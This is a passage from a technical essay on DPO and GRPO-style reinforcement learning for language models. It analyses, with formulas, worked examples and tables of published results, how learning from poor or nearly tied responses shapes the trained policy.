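Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of chosen responses to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and let $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ be the share of rejected ones. The formula assumes that the two sides of each pair are independent draws. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data then prefers $a$ to $b$ in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ to $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's predicted preferences match these shares, which requires

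$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log \frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

This holds for every two responses if

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A response becomes more probable here only when it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones.

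Suppose the reference model explains the seasons correctly half the time. In the training data, 30 per cent of the chosen responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones are correct, so both sources are worse than the reference model. Treat all the wrong answers as one response, with shares of 70 and 80 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the correct explanation with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times \frac{0.3}{0.2}}{0.5 \times \frac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.5 \times \frac{0.7}{0.8}} = \frac{0.75}{1.1875} \approx 0.63.$$

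That is higher than in the chosen responses, the rejected responses or the reference model. SFT on the chosen responses would instead pull the policy down towards 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Pan and colleagues used in their experiments, the ideal probability is above 0.99.

The ceiling appears in a special case they give as an illustration. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model writes the rejected responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel, and the ideal policy reproduces the chosen responses. The ceiling depends on $\beta$ even when the reference model writes the rejected responses. If the reference model is right 50 per cent of the time and the chosen responses are right 60 per cent of the time, the ideal policy is right 60 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ but about 98 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$.

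Developers should not expect numbers like these in practice, because the formula assumes unlimited data and a policy that can set the probability of each response freely, and real training stops well before the optimum. If the correct explanation never appears in either the chosen or the rejected responses, as with the seasons pair alone, its ratio is 0/0 and the formula gives no prediction for it. So the data can limit which responses the comparisons directly promote, but the policy's average quality can still exceed that of the chosen responses.

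Good chosen responses do not guarantee improvement in the formula either. If 80 per cent of the chosen responses and 85 per cent of the rejected ones are correct, the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ is correct only 41 per cent of the time, down from 50.

The same formula may help explain why gains level off as the gap grows. Pan and colleagues point out that changing the rejected responses matters little where chosen responses are rare, because the ratio is tiny either way. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the share of rejected responses that are correct from 20 to 10 per cent could barely help.

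### What could explain the conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers. Improving the chosen responses raised the average of MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K by only about 2 points, whether the gap was large or small. AlpacaEval is one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng's average, so an 8-point change there moves that average by only 0.7. The study by He and colleagues used several judged chat benchmarks and also found that quality had a large effect on AlpacaEval, 9.22 points. But the benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because Tülu reached 36.1 on AlpacaEval with Geng's weak Qwen pairs and only 32.8 with the original data, whose chosen responses were better.

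The policy's strength can't explain why three studies of the same model disagree. It may still determine how good a chosen response must be, and the studies may have tested responses on different sides of that threshold. Geng's AlpacaEval results fit this idea. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 7.2, below Tülu's 12.2, and training on pairs that used its responses as the chosen ones raised Tülu only to 15.8. The three-billion-parameter model scored 17.8, and its pairs raised Tülu to 36.1. The gaps also differed, so quality may not fully explain the larger gain. If Pan's low-quality responses were worse than Tülu's own and the high-quality ones were not, Pan's and Geng's findings largely agree.

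Pan and colleagues don't report how the reward model would score Tülu's own responses, so nobody can check from their results whether chosen responses stop helping once they are better than the policy's own. But in their runs where the rejected response was always the worst one, the AlpacaEval score was still rising as the average chosen score went from −3.22 to −0.93. Unless Tülu's own responses score near the top of that range, quality above the policy's level still helps on this benchmark.

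The groups may also have studied different sizes of gap. If Pan's reward scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.34 means the better response wins about 79 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3.54 means about 97 per cent. Both gaps may already be large enough that widening them adds little. The gap would then look unimportant in Pan's tests, even if moving from a near-tie to a clear preference helps a lot. The seasons pair, with a reward difference of 0.2, is much closer to a tie than Pan's average small-gap pair.

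Geng's results plateau as the gap widens, but He and colleagues found a decline when the gap was very wide. On their scale from 0 to 9, gaps of 2 or 3 points beat gaps of 1 by 1.29 points on average, and beat gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. A developer who pairs the distance answer with random words to widen the gap could therefore make the result worse overall.

"Low quality" meant something different in each study. For Pan it was a lower reward score among the available responses, and for He it was a chosen score of 6 or less out of 9. The chosen responses in Geng's best weak dataset were fairly good by everyday standards. Unlike Yao and colleagues, none of the three tested a dataset in which both responses were reliably wrong, so their results provide little evidence about how bad a chosen response can be before a pair stops helping.

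The results are easiest to reconcile if the better response's quality matters most when it is below the policy's level, and the gap matters most when it is narrow. This is only a guess, because no study varied both across the whole range. If it is right, the seasons pair has two disadvantages for a policy that already explains the tilt of the Earth's axis, because its better response is below the policy's level and the gap is narrow.

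### An experiment that would decide

A better test would score responses on a fixed scale, say from 0 to 10, and use two policies of different strength. One policy's answers might usually score 4 and the other's 7. Researchers would build 12 datasets, one for each combination of four scores for the better response (3, 5, 7 and 9) and three gaps between the two responses' scores (0.5, 1 and 2), then train both policies on every dataset.

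The datasets would need the same prompts and the same number of pairs. The chosen and rejected responses should come from the same mix of models and have similar lengths, because He and colleagues saw results collapse when one source wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones. Half the prompts could be problems with checkable partial credit, such as finding a short path through a network, so that pairs with a narrow quality gap would be labeled correctly. The other half could be ordinary chat requests. The four explanations predict different results from training on these datasets.

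| Explanation | What the experiment would show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Chosen quality has a large effect on judged chat answers and a small one on checkable problems |
| Policy strength | Gains shrink once the chosen score falls below about 4 for the weaker policy and about 7 for the stronger one |
| Size of the gap | Widening the gap from 0.5 to 1 helps much more than widening it from 1 to 2 |
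| How poor "low quality" is | Gains shrink sharply at a chosen score of 3 for both policies |

More than one of these could be true, and the design would show how much each contributes. Three runs for every combination would make 72 training runs. Pang and colleagues report that training an eight-billion-parameter model on all of UltraFeedback takes about 40 minutes on eight H100 processors, so 72 runs of that size would take about two days on the same hardware. Collecting and scoring the responses would probably cost more than the training.

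The most informative result for poor pairs would come from training the stronger policy to prefer responses that score 3 over responses that score 2.5 or 2. If the policy then solved more problems, and fewer when researchers reversed the labels, it would have learned something useful from a small difference between two bad answers. The design needs prompts with responses at every level, so it leaves out problems that no model can solve. Researchers could add some of these problems, using only low-scoring pairs, and test whether the policy starts to solve any.

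## Rewarding the best of several poor samples in reinforcement learning

Most of the pairs discussed so far come from datasets collected before training. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses during training, and a reward model, an LLM judge or an automatic checker scores them. Many methods then reward each response for scoring above the average of the others. If every response to a prompt is poor, the least bad one still scores above average, so training pushes the policy towards it, much as DPO pushes the policy towards the chosen response in a poor pair.

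### How GRPO scores a group of responses

The advantage of a response is the difference between its reward and the reward that the policy can expect on that prompt. Training follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

which pushes towards responses with a positive advantage $A(y)$ and away from those with a negative one. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided that cost with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's case), and each response's advantage is

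$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Subtracting the mean cancels the unknown constant in a reward model's scores. *DeepSeekMath* presents this as a good match for reward models, which also learn from comparisons. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scores' scale as well.

Suppose four poor responses score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.0173, so the best response has an advantage of 0.03/0.0173, or about 1.73. Now suppose three wrong answers score 0 and a right one scores 1. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.433, and the right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, which is also 1.73. The other three responses get −0.58 in both groups. A trivial improvement among poor responses therefore gets the same push as a right answer among wrong ones. (Some implementations compute the standard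 deviation by dividing by $G-1$, which gives 1.5 in both cases.)

In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie. If a judge gives the distance answer 3 and the July answer 2, the distance answer gets +1, and a correct explanation scored 9 would get the same in its place. A group of two is therefore equivalent to a preference pair whose label records only which response is better. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. If four responses are equally bad and the reward model scores one of them 0.04 higher by chance, that response gets an advantage of 1.73.

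In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined a batch from early in a GRPO run with graded rewards and found that 18 per cent of the responses had failed at the task but had a positive advantage. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 prevents this, because every response in an all-wrong group gets the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero. The policy then learns nothing from that group's rewards.

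### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division gives extra weight to questions that are much too easy or much too hard, because their rewards vary least. Their version, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. In the example, the best poor response gets an advantage of 0.03 and the right answer gets 0.75, 25 times as much.

Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, which had made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall. They used right-or-wrong rewards and removed the divisions by length and standard deviation together, so this doesn't show how much removing the standard deviation helps with nearly tied poor responses. *How Does RL Post-training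 Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested division by the standard deviation separately on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and found that it generally made the final model worse.

There is a reasonable case for dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards when rewards are sparse. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) argues that the division emphasises the differences between responses and so keeps the training signal reliable. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, a result that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) credits to earlier work. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small gain on a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50 per cent.

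That extra weight is useful if the rare success came from good reasoning. One right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a right answer in a group where half the answers are right. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that some of this extra weight can reward right answers that did not come from reasoning. The weight is even harder to justify with graded scores, since a small standard deviation may mean only that the responses are almost equally bad.

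Dr. GRPO preserves the size of the differences between rewards, which GRPO normalizes away, but its advantages still don't depend on how high the rewards are overall. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 3 give the same advantages as 7, 7, 7 and 9, so it has the same limitation as the gap-based losses for DPO.

### Skipping groups that all fail

If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ responses in a group are wrong is $(1-p)^G$. With 16 responses, that is 44 per cent for $p = 0.05$ and 85 per cent for $p = 0.01$. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with groups of 16. Nearly 45 per cent of groups had no correct response early in training, and about 35 per cent still had none at the end.

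*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a training system that discards all-wrong and all-right groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. With right-or-wrong rewards, the discarded groups would have given no reward signal anyway, so the benefit comes from the mixed groups that replace them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that all-wrong and all-right groups can still move the policy if the loss includes a penalty for leaving the reference model. The DAPO researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2024 and tested it on the mathematics competition AIME 2024. Plain GRPO scored 30, four other changes raised the score to 42, and adding the filter raised it to 50.

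This filtering is the reinforcement learning version of dropping poor pairs, and it has a similar drawback. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, most groups for hard prompts are discarded, so the policy trains mainly on prompts of medium difficulty. Its own method draws more samples for harder prompts. The gain from filtering may also depend on the setup. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with the filter improved less than the run without it, and the filter required substantially more computation. ByteDance's run also needed more samples, but it took fewer steps, so total training time hardly changed.

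Applying the filter to graded rewards requires a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, the filter would discard the group that scored 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14.

### Ranking the wrong answers

Developers can learn from all-wrong groups by giving some wrong answers more credit than others. Feng and colleagues describe earlier methods that award fractional rewards in such groups or pick out the correct steps in a failed solution. They note that judging intermediate steps is laborious and hard to automate accurately. Yao and colleagues' DPO experiments suggest that a less wrong answer can be worth learning from, but partial credit is risky in GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one wrong answer gets 0.01 of a point and the other three get zero, its advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had earned a full point.

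Feng and colleagues instead rank wrong answers by how confident the policy is in them. Their method, LENS, leaves the reward of a correct answer at 1 and gives a wrong answer $y$ the reward

$$-\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{D(x) - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)},$$

where $D(x)$ reflects the difficulty of the question and equals 1 if there is only one correct answer. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.6 gets −1.5, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets −0.11. The idea is to discourage confident mistakes so that the policy explores other answers. On MATH, LENS beat GRPO with two small models, mostly on the harder questions.

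But a confident answer is not necessarily worse. Suppose a policy gives the distance answer a probability of 0.6 and the July answer 0.1, and a group contains three distance answers and one July answer. LENS passes its rewards through GRPO's formula, which would give the July answer an advantage of 1.73. That may make the policy less likely to repeat a popular misconception, but it favors the answer that the preference label on the seasons pair marks as worse.

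Adding other rewards can also cause training to discourage correct responses. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can have a negative advantage when the reward combines correctness with other qualities. For example, a correct but badly formatted answer could have a negative advantage in a group where the other answers are correct and well formatted.

### Penalising every failure

Another approach is to compare responses with a fixed standard instead of the group's average. Garg and colleagues use whichever is higher, a minimum acceptable reward or the group mean:

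$$A_i = r_i - \max\big(r_{\text{min}},\, \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big).$$

A failed response can then never have a positive advantage. Once the policy does well, the group mean becomes the baseline, and acceptable responses are judged against one another.

*NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary response with the maximum reward to each group before computing the mean and standard deviation, so an all-wrong group gets negative advantages instead of zeros. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tests a simpler rule that gives every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1. The table shows each method applied to the two groups from the first example, with 0.5 as the pass mark where a method needs one.

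| Method | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10: each | 0.14 | 0, 0, 0: each | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| DAPO's filter | Discarded | Discarded | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| NGRPO | −0.53 | −0.42 | −0.82 | 1.22 |
| CoRPO | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed +1 or −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

NGRPO and CoRPO keep the ranking among the poor responses while giving all of them negative advantages, much as APO-down does for pairs.

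A response with a negative advantage can still become more likely, however, because the policy's probabilities have to sum to 1. For example, suppose a toy policy has an independent score for each of two responses, and writes one with a reward of 0.10 three quarters of the time and one with a reward of 0.14 the rest of the time. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, both advantages are negative. When the policy samples the better response, training lowers that response's score, which contributes −0.0675 on average. When it samples the worse response, training lowers the worse response's score and raises the better one's, which contributes +0.075. The better response's score therefore gains 0.0075 overall, the same as with no baseline. The baseline makes no difference on average because pushes in proportion to how often the policy writes each response cancel out, which is the identity from the discussion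 of DPO and imitation.

A baseline can still affect real training, which uses few samples per prompt and limits the size of each update. CoRPO's baseline also varies with the group. But the theory suggests that penalising failures affects how training proceeds more than which poor response the model ends up favouring.

The experimental results are mixed. Garg and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge which of two solutions was correct. The table gives its average accuracy over 16 samples.

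| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other, with almost no difference in the last row. Garg and colleagues think GRPO commits too early to responses that happen to do well in training.

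*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* reported a far larger gain. With groups of four, the fixed +1 or −1 rule reached 73.8 per cent on the school maths problems of GSM8K, compared with 28.4 for Dr. GRPO and 25.5 before training. If the starting success rate were 25.5 per cent on every question, about 31 per cent of groups of four would be all wrong, but only 9 per cent of groups of eight. Dr. GRPO closed much of the gap with groups of eight, although the fixed rule still scored higher.

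Lost signal may not explain the whole gain. With groups of four, Dr. GRPO's average update is 0.75 times the gradient of the success rate, and the fixed rule's is 2 times that gradient. The fixed rule's steps are therefore about 2.7 times as large unless the optimiser rescales them, and a higher learning rate might have helped Dr. GRPO.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found much less benefit from penalising failures. On science questions, training that only penalised wrong answers and training that only rewarded right ones each did about as well as standard GRPO. Training that only rewards right answers learns nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong, so those groups didn't seem necessary on these questions. In a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, penalties alone did better.

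### Choosing a pair from 200 samples

Developers can also turn a policy's own samples into pairs for DPO. They usually sample five responses, then use the one with the highest reward as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports that results stopped improving, and often fell, as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, even though more samples should make the chosen response better.

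Using the very worst response as the rejected one hurt performance. The researchers estimated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for each prompt, then tried all 21 pairings of seven points in that range. When the chosen response was the best of 200, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 43.11 on AlpacaEval 2 with the worst as the rejected response, compared with 48.12 when the rejected response was at $\mu - 2\sigma$, 47.79 at $\mu - \sigma$ and 47.69 at $\mu$. The pairs of best and worst responses had the lowest training loss, which suggests overfitting. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 200 responses lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so it may have obvious faults that the policy rarely produces.

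The recommended method pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of just five. With 400 samples, it scored 49.1, compared with 42.0 for pairing the best with the worst of all 400. The researchers describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$. Under a normal distribution, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but judging by the scores above, the exact position of the rejected response seems to matter little as long as it isn't the worst of all the samples.

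The same experiment allows a comparison of quality with the gap held at two standard deviations. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Model before DPO | $\mu$ over $\mu - 2\sigma$ | $\mu + \sigma$ over $\mu - \sigma$ | $\mu + 2\sigma$ over $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 14.30 | 17.53 | 18.55 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.79 | 43.71 | 47.81 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 12.51 | 13.69 | 16.66 |
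| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.84 | 29.58 | 26.75 |

For three of the four models, better pairs gave steadily better results, which supports the view that the chosen response's quality matters as well as the gap. But these levels are relative to what each policy usually writes for a prompt, so the best sample can still be poor on a fixed scale. If all 200 responses to the seasons question give the distance explanation, the chosen response will be a well-written version of that incorrect explanation.

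### Whether fresh samples get past a hard prompt

With fresh sampling, a response's advantage changes as the policy improves. A response worth 0.14 has a large advantage while the policy mostly writes responses worth 0.10. It has no advantage once the policy usually writes responses worth 0.14, and a negative one when better responses become common. Training on a fixed pair would keep favouring it even then. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct solutions sampled from the current policy with training on ones sampled from the original model. The two did about equally well at first, but fresh samples were clearly better later on.

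This process works if the policy sometimes produces a better response and the reward scores it higher. More samples make a rare success easier to find. A response with a probability of 1 per cent appears in about 5 per cent of groups of 5 and 87 per cent of groups of 200. In the Countdown experiments, larger groups helped the models start learning, but keeping them large after that brought no further benefit.

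Sampling a correct solution does not ensure that the policy learns it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct solutions before and after GRPO. Training usually raised the probabilities of solutions that were already likely, but almost never those of the rarest solutions, which matter most for solving new problems.

When rewards only mark responses right or wrong, reinforcement learning cannot improve a policy that never samples a correct answer, because there is no reward signal, according to Liu and colleagues. Penalising all the failures equally doesn't solve this, since the updates cancel on average and leave only random movement.

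The policy can still learn to solve a prompt on which every sample failed by training on other prompts, because they all share its parameters. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on easy school problems nearly doubled a small model's accuracy on harder tests. They think it strengthened reasoning the model could already do. The fall in the share of all-wrong groups from 45 to 35 per cent shows some progress of this kind, but many groups still fail after training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's performance and the share of problems on which every sample failed. Stronger models would fail on fewer problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that all-wrong groups hold a model back.

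Graded rewards can let a policy keep learning from a prompt that no response solves, but it may learn a better version of the wrong answer. A judge might give an answer that attributes the seasons to the Earth's distance from the Sun more credit for clearer wording, a good diagram and a correct remark about the two hemispheres. The policy would get all of that credit without mentioning the tilt of the Earth's axis. To learn the right explanation, it would need a reward for some step towards it, or a correct answer from another source.
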